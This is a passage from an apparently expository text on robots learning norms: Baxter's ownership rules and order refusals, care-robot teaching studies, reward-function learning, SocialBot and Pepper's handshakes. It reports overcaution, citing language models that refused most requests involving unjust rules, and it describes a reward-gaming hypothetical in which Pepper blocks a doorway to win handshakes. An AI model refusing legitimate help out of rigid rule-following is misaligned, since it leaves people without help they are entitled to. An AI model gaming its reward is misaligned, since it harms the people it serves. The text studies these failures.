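Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the block has an owner. Its rule forbids throwing away owned blocks, so P(forbidden | owned) is 1. Suppose it also has a rule against throwing away anything from one part of the table, and is 40 percent sure that the block is in that part. Throwing away an unowned block would then be forbidden with probability 0.4. The total probability that throwing the block away is forbidden is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Once someone says "don't trash that", the probability that the block has an owner rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

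The better the other explanation for the ban, the less the robot learns about ownership. If an unowned block would be forbidden with probability 0.8, the robot's estimate that the block is owned would rise only to 0.56. If nothing else could explain the ban, the estimate would rise to 1. If none of the robot's rules mentioned owners, the estimate would not change, because the ban would be equally likely whether or not the block was owned.

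The formula does not take into account who is speaking. When Tan forbids Baxter to do something with a block but doesn't claim the block, the formula raises the probability that Brawer owns it by the same factor as the probability that Tan does. By contrast, four- and five-year-olds who see one character give or refuse another permission to use an object tend to conclude that the first character owns it.

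If more than 10 percent of the instructions the robot has received conflict with its rules, it looks for new rules. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its estimate of who owns the object. With 20 instructions, one conflict is only 5 percent, so the robot would conclude that the block probably has an owner. Three conflicts would be 15 percent, so it would look for a new rule. With fewer than ten instructions, a single conflict exceeds the limit, so a newly started robot tries to revise its rules at every conflict, while an experienced one tends to keep them.

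Tan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb. Ideally, the robot would calculate the probabilities of rules and owners together, but they had no sensible way to estimate in advance how likely each possible rule is. To prevent one kind of circular reasoning, they did not let the robot use a rule to infer that an object has an owner and then count that inference as evidence for the rule.

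### Twenty blocks and three people

The researchers tested the system in simulation, using 20 blocks and three simulated people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five belonged to nobody. The robot had to learn three rules: don't throw away anything that has an owner, don't pick up anything that belongs to the second person, and don't collect anything red. The table shows how accurately the learned rules separated forbidden actions from allowed ones, averaged over 100 trials. (The paper's text once gives the middle share as 75 percent, but its results table gives 50.)

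| What the robot knew about owners | Instructions for all blocks | For half | For a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners known with 40 to 80 percent certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| No rule learning, everything allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The scores with instructions for a quarter of the blocks are less impressive than they look, because a robot could get about 75 percent by giving the more common answer for each action, without knowing anything about owners or colors. Of the 20 blocks, 15 had owners, so a robot that never threw anything away would be right 75 percent of the time. The bans on picking up and collecting each covered about five blocks, so always allowing those actions would also be right about 75 percent of the time. With instructions for half of the blocks, the robot did clearly better than that. When it also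 knew the owners for certain, its rules generally meant the same as the real ones. With less information, its rules often fit the examples but meant something else.

Baxter's program also predicted who owned blocks that nobody had claimed. It treated objects with similar positions, colors and times of last use as probably having the same owner. After learning the owners of half the blocks, it was about 90 percent accurate on the rest. The simulation made this fairly easy, because each person's blocks lay close together and their owner handled them about every 10 seconds, compared with about every 1,000 seconds for anyone else.

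In a more realistic test, the robot started without any rules and had to learn them while working. The researchers told it to throw away or collect everything unless a rule forbade it. After each mistake, the simulation indicated whether the action was allowed and, if ownership mattered, who owned the object.

| Task | Mistakes with learning | Mistakes if the robot assumed everything was allowed |
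|---|---|---|
| Throw everything away | 6.32 | 15 |
| Collect everything | 6.30 | 8.75 |

The robot avoided more than half of the mistakes when throwing blocks away and a little over a quarter when collecting them. The first figure rather overstates its success, though, because refusing to throw anything away would have produced only five mistakes, one for each unowned block. Refusing to collect anything would have produced 11.25. The robot did show that it could learn either task from about six corrections, without knowing in advance whether acting or refusing would produce fewer mistakes.

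### Refusing an order

The researchers also filmed three scenarios with the real robot. According to Science News' *This robot learned not to mess with other people's stuff*, the first began with Tan handling only the red blocks, and Baxter inferred from this that they all belonged to one person. Tan then claimed one of them, saying "No Baxter, that's mine!", and the robot extended the ban to the rest, clearing the table but leaving every red block where it was.

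In the second scenario, Jake Brawer told the robot, Baxter, to throw away one of the red blocks. Baxter apologized and refused, saying it was "forbidden to throw it away" if the block belonged to Tan, Science News reports. Brawer then said the block was his alone and repeated the order, and Baxter threw it away.

In the third scenario, Baxter learned a rule from examples. It already knew who owned which block. After people had forbidden it to pick up several owned blocks and allowed it to pick up an unowned one, it refused to pick up another of Tan's blocks, although nobody had instructed it about that block.

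In the second scenario, Baxter refused one person's order because of a rule it had learned from another, which is unusual among the robots described so far. Nexi and the TurtleBot learned only how to behave, and nobody gave them an order that conflicted with what they had learned.

Engineers have long argued that robots need some ability to refuse orders. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) summarizes five checks that Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed for a robot given an order: whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do it now given its other goals, whether its social role obliges it to, and whether the task would violate a norm. Baxter refused because the task would have violated a norm, which it had learned from a person it had worked with rather than from its programmers.

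Slavkovik and colleagues want a refusal of this kind to include both the norm and the reasons for it. Baxter gave only the norm, which is roughly what young children do. *Because it's hers*, a study of how preschoolers explain when it is acceptable to use an object, found that the younger ones often mentioned ownership when explaining why using it was unacceptable. But a child can presumably also tell that the owner would be upset, and nothing in Baxter's program represents that.

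It is less clear when a person should be able to overrule such a refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues would generally allow it when the robot objects on legal, ethical or social grounds, provided the person discusses the objection with the robot and accepts liability. They would not allow it when an order endangers bystanders, because the person giving the order cannot accept a risk on someone else's behalf. By the same reasoning, Brawer could not consent to the loss of Tan's block, so his willingness to accept the blame would not justify Baxter destroying it.

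A robot can also follow rules too rigidly. In *Blind Refusal* (2026), Pattison and Manuali asked language models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that had justified exceptions. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests, and in most cases they discussed the problem with the rule but still declined to help. Unlike these models, Baxter had no way to assess whether a rule made sense in a particular case. It would refuse to throw away Tan's moldy sandwich, just as it would refuse to throw away Tan's wallet, until someone gave it an exception.

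### Whose claim should the robot believe?

Brawer got Baxter to throw the block away by saying that it was his. Baxter had good evidence that the block was Tan's, since Tan had handled the red blocks and claimed this one, but a direct claim replaced the robot's prediction. Anyone willing to lie could therefore get it to throw away someone else's things. If Brawer had said only that the block was his too, the robot would have recorded him and Tan as joint owners, and the rule about Tan's property would presumably still have applied.

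A better robot would check a claim against what it has seen. Researchers have since made progress on this part of the problem, mostly so that robots can respond to requests such as "bring me my cup". In *Whose Is This?* (2026), Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues simulated a home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects. A language model estimated who owned each object from the family members' roles and records of who had used what, and the robot asked when the estimate was uncertain.

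This robot identified the exact owner or owners of 98.8 percent of the objects. A simple method that assigned each object to its last user, loosely modeled on Baxter, was right for 58.8 percent. The simple method was always right when only the owner used an object, but it was right for only 60 percent of the objects that people sometimes borrowed and 11 percent of those they shared. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Baxter, which also used claims, prohibitions and the positions of objects. The new robot asked about 28 questions for 34 objects, and without any questions its accuracy fell to 57.4 percent, slightly below that of the last-user method.

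*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) presents a system that learns who owns what by watching people, so that they do not have to answer questions. It records who uses each object, and treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it. It can also conclude that an object is shared or that its owner is unknown. On 30 questions about three hours of sitcom footage, it was right 84 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent when the researchers deliberately mixed up people's identities in half of the cases. In a real office, a four-legged Spot robot using the system went to the right object in at least nine of ten attempts at each of four tasks involving ownership.

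Such records could help a robot like Baxter check a stranger's claim, but the robot would have to keep a long-term log of what people do with their belongings, which Huber and colleagues acknowledge is a privacy concern. Both systems address who owns an object, but neither contains the norms that make ownership matter, including any rule about what a robot may do with someone else's property.

A complete record of events does not always settle who owns something. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented 42 disputes to 108 people in China and to 24 language-model setups. In one, a person uncovers a piece of amber, but a wave carries it off before they pick it up, and someone else later finds it. Each respondent divided 100 points among the claimants. Overall, the models' answers were about as close to people's as people's were to each other's, but the models tended to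 split ownership more evenly. For the amber, most people gave the later finder all 100 points, while the models' answers clustered around 40 and 70.

The models also gave a later holder about 16 points more in a scenario where other people recognized that holder as the owner than in one where they didn't, while humans gave about 4 points fewer. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so recognition may not be the whole explanation. Still, the result suggests that replacing Baxter's trust in claims with a language model's judgment might create a new weakness, because a few people who backed up a false claim could have too much influence.

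### What the rule leaves out

Tan's reprimand taught Baxter a rule, but the robot followed it because the researchers had programmed it to check for bans before acting and to obey those above the threshold. Without this check, Baxter would have kept its rule about Tan's property but thrown the blocks away anyway. Leonardo's designers likewise chose to make it avoid anything with a negative mark.

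The supplied vocabulary also limits what Baxter can learn. If someone says "Don't throw that away, it was my grandmother's," the robot cannot store the reason because its conditions include nothing about sentimental value. It could represent the block's owner or color, and might wrongly treat one of those as the reason. Scheutz, who was not involved in the work, told Science News it was an open question whether the approach would work in more realistic settings. As an example of why this matters, he said a robot told to build a fence should not take the boards from the neighbor's fence.

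Each rule covers only one kind of action. A ban on throwing away Tan's blocks did not forbid hiding them, breaking them or giving them to Brawer, which would each need their own rule. A person who respects other people's belongings does not need a separate instruction for each of these actions. Baxter had learned specific norms about property, but not the value behind them.

The rules also apply only to what Baxter does. If Brawer had thrown away Tan's block himself, no rule would have led the robot to object. In *Young children's understanding of violations of property rights*, Rossano, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested children in almost the same situation, with an actor who took an object and tried to throw it away. Two- and three-year-olds both protested frequently if the object was their own, but only the three-year-olds protested more when it belonged to a third person than when it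 belonged to the actor. Tan and colleagues leave norms that apply to every agent to future work, along with borrowing and conflicts between norms. They also suggest that robots could learn norms by watching how people treat each other's things, whereas Baxter learned only from instructions addressed to it.

### Results on the six tests

Baxter passes the origin test because people's instructions changed what it avoided. It passes the absence test weakly. In the simulations, when nobody corrected the robot, it treated its own prediction as correct and stored it as another example, so the lack of correction reinforced its rules. But like the TurtleBot, it could not detect whether anyone was watching.

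The robot passes the transfer test because it extended bans to new blocks according to who owned them, though not to other kinds of action. It passes the cost test because it followed rules over both a task and an order, although its designers had given rules priority over both. It fails the test of others because it could not represent a rule about anyone else's behavior.

Baxter passes the test of reasons in a narrow sense. When Brawer claimed the block, the robot kept its rule about Tan's property but acted differently because it had new information about who owned the block. It could not judge whether the claim was true or whether the rule served any purpose.

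## People teaching a simulated care robot how to behave

Baxter's rules could only forbid actions, and the people who taught it in the demonstrations had also designed it. A robot that assists nurses would also need to know what it should do, such as announce itself when it brings a patient medication. It would have to learn this from hospital staff who know nothing about its software. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, has worked on both problems with Vivienne Chi, Eric Rosen and others, mostly using simulated robots.

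Their work follows an earlier project by Brown and Tufts universities, partly funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) gives the example of a phone ringing in a quiet library. Most people would silence it, whisper into it and go outside before talking normally, but an automatic answering system would not. The program's manager, Reza Ghanadan, explains that norms are hard for machines because there are so many, only a few apply in any one situation, and they can conflict and change.

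### The parts of a norm

Malle and colleagues write their definition of a norm as a list of five parts:

N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

The table applies it to one of their hospital examples. The two numbers are invented.

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the community | staff and patients of a hospital |
| C | the context | delivering medication in a patient's room |
| A | the action | announcing oneself |
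| D_f | how strongly people demand the action of each other | +0.8 |
| P | how many people actually do it | 90% |

D_f ranges from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for something permitted, to +1 for the strongest prescription, a norm that people should do something. Taking milk in coffee would have a high P but a D_f near 0.

Which norm applies depends largely on the context. A robot might first learn to be quiet in a patient's room, and later learn to answer if the patient asks a question and to announce itself when bringing medication. These norms seem to contradict each other until the robot treats "delivering medication in a patient's room" as a separate, narrower context.

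Malle and colleagues also propose rating efficiency on the same scale as the norms. Suppose "be efficient" has a strength of 0.3 and "announce yourself" has a strength of 0.8. Entering the room silently would carry a penalty of 0.8 and stopping to announce itself a penalty of only 0.3, so the robot would announce itself. In an emergency, the strength of "be efficient" might rise to 0.9, and the robot would enter silently. Baum and colleagues allow this kind of exception, in which one norm overrides another.

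The robot would lose points for breaking a norm but gain none for keeping one. Otherwise, it could collect points endlessly just by not crashing into things. It could also follow a norm that had never brought it a reward, without knowing what the result would be, by assuming that the community had found the result acceptable. The robot would therefore not depend on praise, though it would still rely on the community's judgment of what is worth doing. As of 2020, the group had not fully tested this design.

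### What people list and what they recognize

To find out which norms a robot should start with, Malle and colleagues recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw four of eight pictures of places such as a library, a beach and a restaurant, and had up to a minute per picture to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do.

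People listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per place on average, and about 1.5 fewer when asked about prohibitions. They also agreed more about prescriptions. On average, 77 percent of the people asked to list prescriptions for a place named the most popular one. The researchers then checked whether the ten most popular norms of each type for each place also appeared on the lists for other places.

| | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
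|---|---|---|
| Appeared on the list for one place only | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 37 of 80 (46%) |
| Average number of other places where a norm reappeared | 0.125 | 1.05 |

In a second study, 100 people looked at pictures of four places. For each place, they saw 14 actions and pressed a key to say whether people were supposed to do them there, or whether the actions were prohibited there. Half of the actions came from the top of the list for that place, and half from the lists for other places.

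People accepted more than 90 percent of the prescriptions that belonged to the place and about half of those from elsewhere. They distinguished much less between prohibitions that belonged to the place and those that didn't, accepting between 70 and 82 percent in every case. They recognized a prescription that belonged to the place in about 1.1 seconds, compared with about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds for a prohibition.

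The 87.5 percent figure probably exaggerates how closely prescriptions are tied to one place. If people accept half of the prescriptions from other places, many must apply more widely than the lists indicate but not come to mind within a minute. But the same difference between prescriptions and prohibitions appeared in both studies, so it is probably real. None of the eight pictures showed a hospital. For a nursing robot, Malle and colleagues would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved.

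### The trouble with teaching by "no"

These results suggest that a robot taught mainly by being told "no", as Baxter was, would learn slowly. Suppose a robot at a patient's door has ten possible actions. A nurse who forbids one still leaves the robot nine to choose from, whereas a nurse who says "knock first" tells it which one to take.

The robot also has to guess whether a prohibition applies in other places. If someone tells it to do something in a patient's room, it can assume that the instruction applies only to patients' rooms and will often be right. If someone tells it not to do something, it has little basis for guessing, since about half of the prohibitions in the first study appeared for one place and the rest for several. A prohibition that does apply elsewhere will save the robot some lessons there.

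A care robot would not learn much by watching people in a hospital where everyone behaves well, because it would rarely see anyone break a prohibition and so would not see how others react. Malle and colleagues therefore suggest a training game, in text or virtual reality, in which the robot proposes actions and people correct it before it can do any harm. They expect that the robot may misjudge where it is, not know a norm, or give a norm the wrong strength. A person could correct these mistakes by saying that this isn't the patient's room, that the robot also has to ask the chief physician, or that knocking is more important than being quick. The robot could not tell from a bare "no" which mistake it had made.

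### How people choose to teach

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), Chi and Malle had participants teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Participants could either tell the robot what to do or evaluate the action it proposed, and 89.5 percent of them used both methods. Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much progress it had made. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), Chi and Malle report that the choice also depended on how much people had come to trust the robot.

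Sophie's trainers, who could send only rewards, tried to use praise to give instructions. Chi and Malle's result suggests that people generally want to give both instructions and feedback, not just in the cake-baking game.

Teaching a robot also affects what people think of it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned participants either to teach a virtual care robot or to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. The teachers lost less trust during the early mistakes than the supervisors did, and they came to trust the robot more on additional tasks. They also took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

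The experimenters controlled how the robot improved, so the teachers were taking credit for progress they had not caused, as did the people who trained preprogrammed dogs. A teacher's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a robot has learned anything from her.

The group has continued to work on trust. Brown University lists a 2025 paper by Chi and Malle, *Teaching methods shape expectations, but performance determines human trust in robot learners*. The 2024 experiment had shown that involvement can reduce the effect of early mistakes, but the newer title suggests that trust ultimately depends on how well the robot behaves. Another 2025 paper, by Elizabeth Phillips and Malle, is about how a robot's justifications can repair trust even when people disagree with the robot morally. A paper due to appear in 2026 is about how people might understand the sounds of a companion robot that cannot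 speak.

### From instructions and praise to a reward function

In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues developed an algorithm that lets a simulated robot learn from both demonstrations and evaluative feedback. The robot moved on a grid of five by ten squares, each in one of five colors. It had to reach a square of the goal color and avoid squares of a forbidden color, which represented off-limits rooms.

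The robot keeps an estimate of how much reward each color is worth and uses the estimates to plan its route. It does not always take the step that looks best. It takes each possible step with a probability π that increases with the step's estimated value. When the teacher responds, the robot adjusts its estimates, w:

after an instruction: Δw = α · ∇log π(instructed step)

after an evaluation: Δw = α · f · ∇log π(step taken)

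As before, α is the learning rate and f is the teacher's evaluation. ∇log π is the direction in which to change the estimates to make the step more likely. An instruction therefore has the same effect as an evaluation of +1 for a step the robot may not have taken. In effect, the algorithm searches for the reward function that would make the steps the teacher instructs the robot's most likely choices. It also makes the steps she praised more likely and those she criticized less likely.

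The formula for evaluations is equivalent to COACH's. But here it changes the value the robot assigns to each color, so what the robot learns about one red square applies to all red squares.

Suppose the robot stands between a yellow square and a red one and looks only one step ahead. It values both colors at 0, and the learning rate is 1. The teacher tells it to take the yellow square. Later, the robot enters the red square from the same place, and the teacher gives it −2.

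| | Value of yellow | Value of red | Chance of choosing yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| After the instruction | 0.50 | −0.50 | 73% |
| After the evaluation | 1.96 | −1.96 | 98% |

The teacher may only have meant that red was off limits, but yellow's value has risen by exactly as much as red's has fallen. If the robot later has to choose between yellow and blue, it will favor yellow for no good reason. Researchers have long known that many different reward functions can produce the same behavior, so a robot that behaves well during its lessons may still have misunderstood what it was taught.

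Hsiung and colleagues tested the algorithm with simulated teachers rather than people. One teacher judged each step by its long-term consequences, given how the robot currently behaved. With this teacher, robots that gave a lot of weight to future rewards reached the goal but entered many forbidden squares, while robots that gave them little weight mostly avoided those squares but rarely reached the goal.

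Another simulated teacher judged only the latest step, assuming the robot would do everything right from then on, and immediately penalized it for entering a forbidden square. Far-sighted robots with this teacher reached the goal and broke few rules. Hsiung and colleagues explain that this feedback fit the way the robots learned, because they treated every evaluation as a judgment of the step they had just taken.

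Mixing the two methods also worked well. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach the goal. A mixture of 70 percent instruction and 30 percent evaluation seemed the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference. However, the simulated teachers switched between methods at random, unlike Chi and Malle's participants.

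A later version, in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), let teachers say which rooms were acceptable instead of directing the robot through each one. This is closer to how people usually state a norm, since a nurse would say "stay out of the operating room" rather than correct each of the robot's steps. The robot learned faster and performed better.

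### Is a reward function enough?

Rosen and his coauthors describe the norms for a given context as a reward function. But in 2020, Malle, Rosen and colleagues warned that a plain reward function cannot represent the difference between a community's norm and one person's preference. The 2022 algorithm does not solve this problem. In its reward function, a color can stand for a context, and the color's value roughly corresponds to the strength of a demand, but nothing represents the community or how many of its members follow the norm.

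A nurse might keep sending the robot out of the break room because she finds it annoying, and out of the operating room because the hospital bans robots there. The robot would then avoid both rooms even on her day off, when nobody would mind it in the break room. Averaging scores from more teachers would not necessarily help. If ten nurses each score the break room −1, the average is −1. If one nurse scores it −10 and the other nine don't care, the average is also −1, although only the first case looks like a norm.

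The algorithm also departs from the 2020 proposal, in which Malle and colleagues argued that a norm gives value to an action itself, apart from the state it leads to. For example, a robot can deliver the same information politely or bluntly. In the grid, the reward depends only on the color of the square the robot enters, so the algorithm would need a richer description of the world to learn such manners.

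Hsiung and colleagues wanted to find out whether a robot could combine two ways of teaching, and it could. They leave disagreement between people for later, suggesting that the robot might ask them to resolve it. An engineer could also give the robot a separate reward function for each teacher and have it count how many of them agree. That might work, but the count, rather than any of the reward functions, would then contain the information that made something a norm.

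In *What Properties of Norms can we Implement in Robots?* (2023), Malle, Rosen, Chi and another coauthor instead propose representing norms with behavior trees, which are branching programs that check conditions in a set order to choose an action. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keep the reward but add constraints. Their learner infers from expert demonstrations which actions may be obligatory or permitted in a given state, and must then take the obligatory ones. This speeds up learning because there are fewer possibilities to explore. It also prevents a large reward from outweighing an obligation, which can happen when both are numbers in the same sum.

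### Learning norms from ordinary sentences

Taylor Olson and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University did not use rewards. Their paper *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2021) describes a program that reads sentences such as "You should not steal" and "People sometimes steal", and stores what people ought to do separately from what they commonly do.

They disagree with Malle's definition, which requires enough people to follow a norm as well as demand it. They point out that cheating is quite common, but few people would say it is permissible. Their view seems right for a robot, which should disinfect its hands even in a hospital where many of the staff forget to. Malle's formula also has separate numbers for demand and prevalence, so the two groups differ mainly over whether a widely ignored demand still counts as a norm.

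Olson and Forbus's program has to decide what to believe when people contradict each other. In their example, a bus driver says that you may eat on the bus, two friends say that you should not, a stranger says that you should, and a sign says that you can. The program trusts each statement with a weight of 0.9 and leaves the remaining 0.1 open. It combines the statements using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for adding up uncertain evidence. For a view that n of the five statements support, the calculation is

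weight = (1 − 0.1ⁿ) × 0.1⁵⁻ⁿ

The first part is the chance that at least one supporter is reliable, and the second is the chance that everyone else is unreliable. The program then rescales the weights to add up to 100 percent.

| Eating on the bus is | Statements | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| optional | 2 | 0.00099 | 47.6% |
| forbidden | 2 | 0.00099 | 47.6% |
| obligatory | 1 | 0.00009 | 4.3% |
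| undecided | – | 0.00001 | 0.5% |

The program accepts a view at about 90 percent, so it would not reach a decision here. If one more friend said "don't", the share for "forbidden" would rise to just over 90 percent, and the program would accept the ban. Three of the six sources would still allow eating, but their support would be split between "may" and "should". The program gives the driver and the sign, which presumably represent the bus company, no more weight than the stranger. Steinert and Coggins include the tyranny of the majority among seven problems they see with robots that comply with norms, and this method could accept a ban without a majority.

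In tests, the program recognized all 100 sentences that expressed a norm or a common practice, and wrongly flagged four of 135 others. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learned. This shows that it could store what people told it, at least in simple sentences that Olson and Forbus had written or had simplified from other sources, but the tests did not require it to act on that information.

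A program that believes what people tell it can also learn racial stereotypes or outdated ideas about women, as the closing discussion of *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* acknowledges. In *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, Olson and Forbus (2023) respond by building some moral prohibitions into the program. The revised program could still judge moral situations correctly when people tried to teach it the opposite, and it continued to learn ordinary conventions. This is a sensible precaution, but a robot with this software would get those prohibitions from its programmers, not from the people around it.

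SocialBot, the latest system from Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, keeps a separate record of what each person has said. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) gives the example of a woman named Karli, who keeps changing her mind about who may see her medical information. SocialBot can start by assuming that it may not share anything, then apply a few rules to decide which statement prevails.

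| What Karli says | What SocialBot may share |
|---|---|
| "You may tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." | her prescriptions, with her husband only |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children," and later "Do not share my medical records." | nothing, even with her children |
| "You may share my medical records" and, before or after that, "Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking." | everything except her prescriptions to her husband |

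So a narrow ban limits a broad permission regardless of which Karli states first, but a later broad ban cancels an earlier, narrower permission. If Karli divorced and remarried, and someone updated SocialBot's facts, her permission about her husband would pass to the new husband without a new instruction. She may not want that, and Olson and colleagues stress that what a person has said is only an estimate of what she believes.

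SocialBot records who said what, so it doesn't confuse Karli's wishes with anyone else's, but it cannot represent what a whole community demands. Its norms can also block a plan but never start one. When Karli says it must tell her children about her health, SocialBot learns only that it is allowed to. A care robot built this way would respect a patient's privacy but would never announce itself at the door unless someone had separately given it a plan to do so. This is a considerable gap, because people in the Brown studies readily thought of things one is supposed to do.

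### Results on the six tests

The simulated robot on the grid passes the origin test because feedback determined which colors it sought and avoided, although programs gave the feedback. It passes the absence test only weakly, because its estimates stayed the same without feedback but it could not tell whether anyone was watching. Its results on the cost test were mixed. With some combinations of teacher and learner, it crossed forbidden squares on the way to the goal. It never faced the tests of transfer and of others. It fails the test of reasons because only more feedback could change its estimates.

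The robot in Chi and Malle's 2024 experiment fails the origin test because its teachers did not cause its improvement. SocialBot passes that test because people's statements change what it will share. SocialBot also passes the test of reasons in the same narrow sense as Baxter, since it applies a rule differently when the facts change.

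## Robots that learned manners in public places and classrooms

Study participants taught the simulated care robot, which existed only on a screen, whereas a robot in a cafeteria meets people who have come for lunch. Berenson worked among museum visitors, but it learned their taste in art rather than how to treat them. In Japan, a robot called Pepper learned from passers-by when to offer its hand. In England, a robot tutor learned from an adult how to support schoolchildren during a game, then did so on its own.

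### Pepper and the handshake

Pepper is a child-sized humanoid robot. Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017), in *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put one in places such as a cafeteria, a department reception and common rooms for 14 days, about four hours a day. It could wait, look toward a person, wave and say hello, or hold out its right hand for a few seconds. A woolen glove on that hand hid a touch sensor. If it registered a touch, the robot closed its hand, said "Nice to meet you" and received a reward of 1. If nobody touched the hand, the reward was −0.1. The other three actions always earned 0.

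The researchers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from raw data, such as camera images, how much reward each action will eventually bring. Pepper had two such networks. One received the last eight grayscale images from a camera in its forehead, and the other received the last eight images from a sensor that measures distance. Each therefore saw a little under a second of the scene. The robot averaged their estimates and took the action with the highest one. Both networks learned by the same rule:

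Q(s, a) = average of [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

As before, Q(s, a) is an action's long-run value and γ is the discount factor, here 0.99. The immediate reward is r, and max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next situation. A wave could therefore gain value even though it brought no immediate reward. If waving at someone led to a situation in which offering a hand was worth 0.8, the wave would be worth 0.99 × 0.8, or about 0.79. In one recorded sequence, Pepper waited while nobody was there, looked at two people when they appeared, waved, and then got a handshake.

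Pepper updated its networks only after each day's session, because pausing to compute in front of people would have been rude. During the day, it mixed its best guesses with random actions, as reinforcement learners do to discover what works. The share of random actions was supposed to fall from 100 to 10 percent over 28,000 steps, but the internet connection limited the robot to 13,938, so it was still picking about 55 percent of its actions at random at the end. As a result, people saw little learned social behavior for most of the two weeks.

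### How people judged its choices

Three volunteers judged whether the trained robot had chosen the right action in 560 new situations, each shown to them as eight images. If most thought the choice was wrong, they agreed on a better one. The paper reports an accuracy of 95.3 percent, but this figure apparently treats each of the four actions as a separate yes-or-no decision, so the robot gets credit for every wrong action it avoids. A robot choosing at random would score 62.5 percent this way. The volunteers accepted the robot's choice in 90.7 percent of situations, which is still high. With only the grayscale images the figure was 71.8 percent, and with only the distance images it was 66.2 percent.

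The volunteers may have been lenient, because they saw the robot's choice before giving their own opinion and several actions could be suitable. They were also not the people the robot had greeted.

Pepper waited when someone was working on a laptop, carrying things or walking away. It waved at a person coming down the stairs toward it. Qureshi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Pepper understood people's activities and intentions. A simpler explanation is that the robot had learned which scenes rarely lead to a handshake. It left people with full hands alone because it expected to lose 0.1 points otherwise, rather than out of consideration for them.

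The size of that penalty largely determined how readily the robot offered its hand. If the robot looks only one step ahead and the alternative to offering its hand is worth 0, then with a penalty of c, it should offer its hand whenever the chance of a handshake is greater than c / (1 + c).

| Penalty for an ignored hand | Chance of a handshake needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | any chance at all |
| 0.1 | 9% |
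| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |

The researchers trained a network with each of these penalties. With no penalty the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to, a change they describe as "amiable to rude". The volunteers approved of the version with a penalty of 0.1 more than the others. Passers-by taught Pepper how likely a handshake was in each situation, but the researchers decided how likely it had to be before the robot held out its hand.

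### Rewarding the robot for predicting people

Handshakes are rare, so the robot received few rewards to learn from. In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) replaced the handshake reward with one based on predicting people's responses, and retrained the robot on the recordings from the original 14 days. A second network took the scene and the robot's chosen action as input and predicted whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow. The robot received 1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all three were wrong, and 0 otherwise.

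The table compares the two versions. The handshake rates come from a single two-hour session in public for each version, on different days.

| | Handshake reward | Prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choices the volunteers accepted | 94.8% | 96.8% |
| Waved when the volunteers thought it should | 69% | 96% |
| Offered its hand when they thought it should not | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Offered handshakes that people accepted | 48% | 51% |

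A robot acting at random got a handshake in 17 percent of its attempts. The two trained versions differed overall by only about 11 of the 560 choices, or two percentage points. The handshake version had scored 90.7 percent in the earlier paper, so a difference that small could easily come from the judging. The differences in waving and in unwanted handshakes are more interesting because they fit the idea that a robot rewarded only for handshakes will try to shake hands too soon.

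On recordings, the network predicted all three reactions correctly 88.9 percent of the time. But in its public session the robot earned only 66 points in 600 steps, which under the published reward rule means that all three predictions were right in fewer than one step in five. Qureshi and colleagues blame the robot's lack of memory. If someone shook its hand and stayed where they were, it saw the same scene and offered its hand again, and after a few seconds people stopped responding. This probably doesn't fully explain the low score, since a person who ignores a robot should be easy to predict. The volunteers could not have noticed the memory problem, because they judged each choice separately from less than a second of images.

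### What if rudeness brought more handshakes?

Pepper looked polite partly because its four actions gave it little opportunity to be rude. Suppose it could also block a doorway with its hand out, and 70 percent of people shook the hand to get past. Not counting later rewards, the expected reward for blocking the door would be 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.67, compared with about 0.43 for offering a hand in the ordinary way, at the 48 percent success rate measured in public, so the robot would learn to block the door. Pepper's touch sensor could not distinguish a friendly handshake from an irritated one, or even from a bag brushing against the glove.

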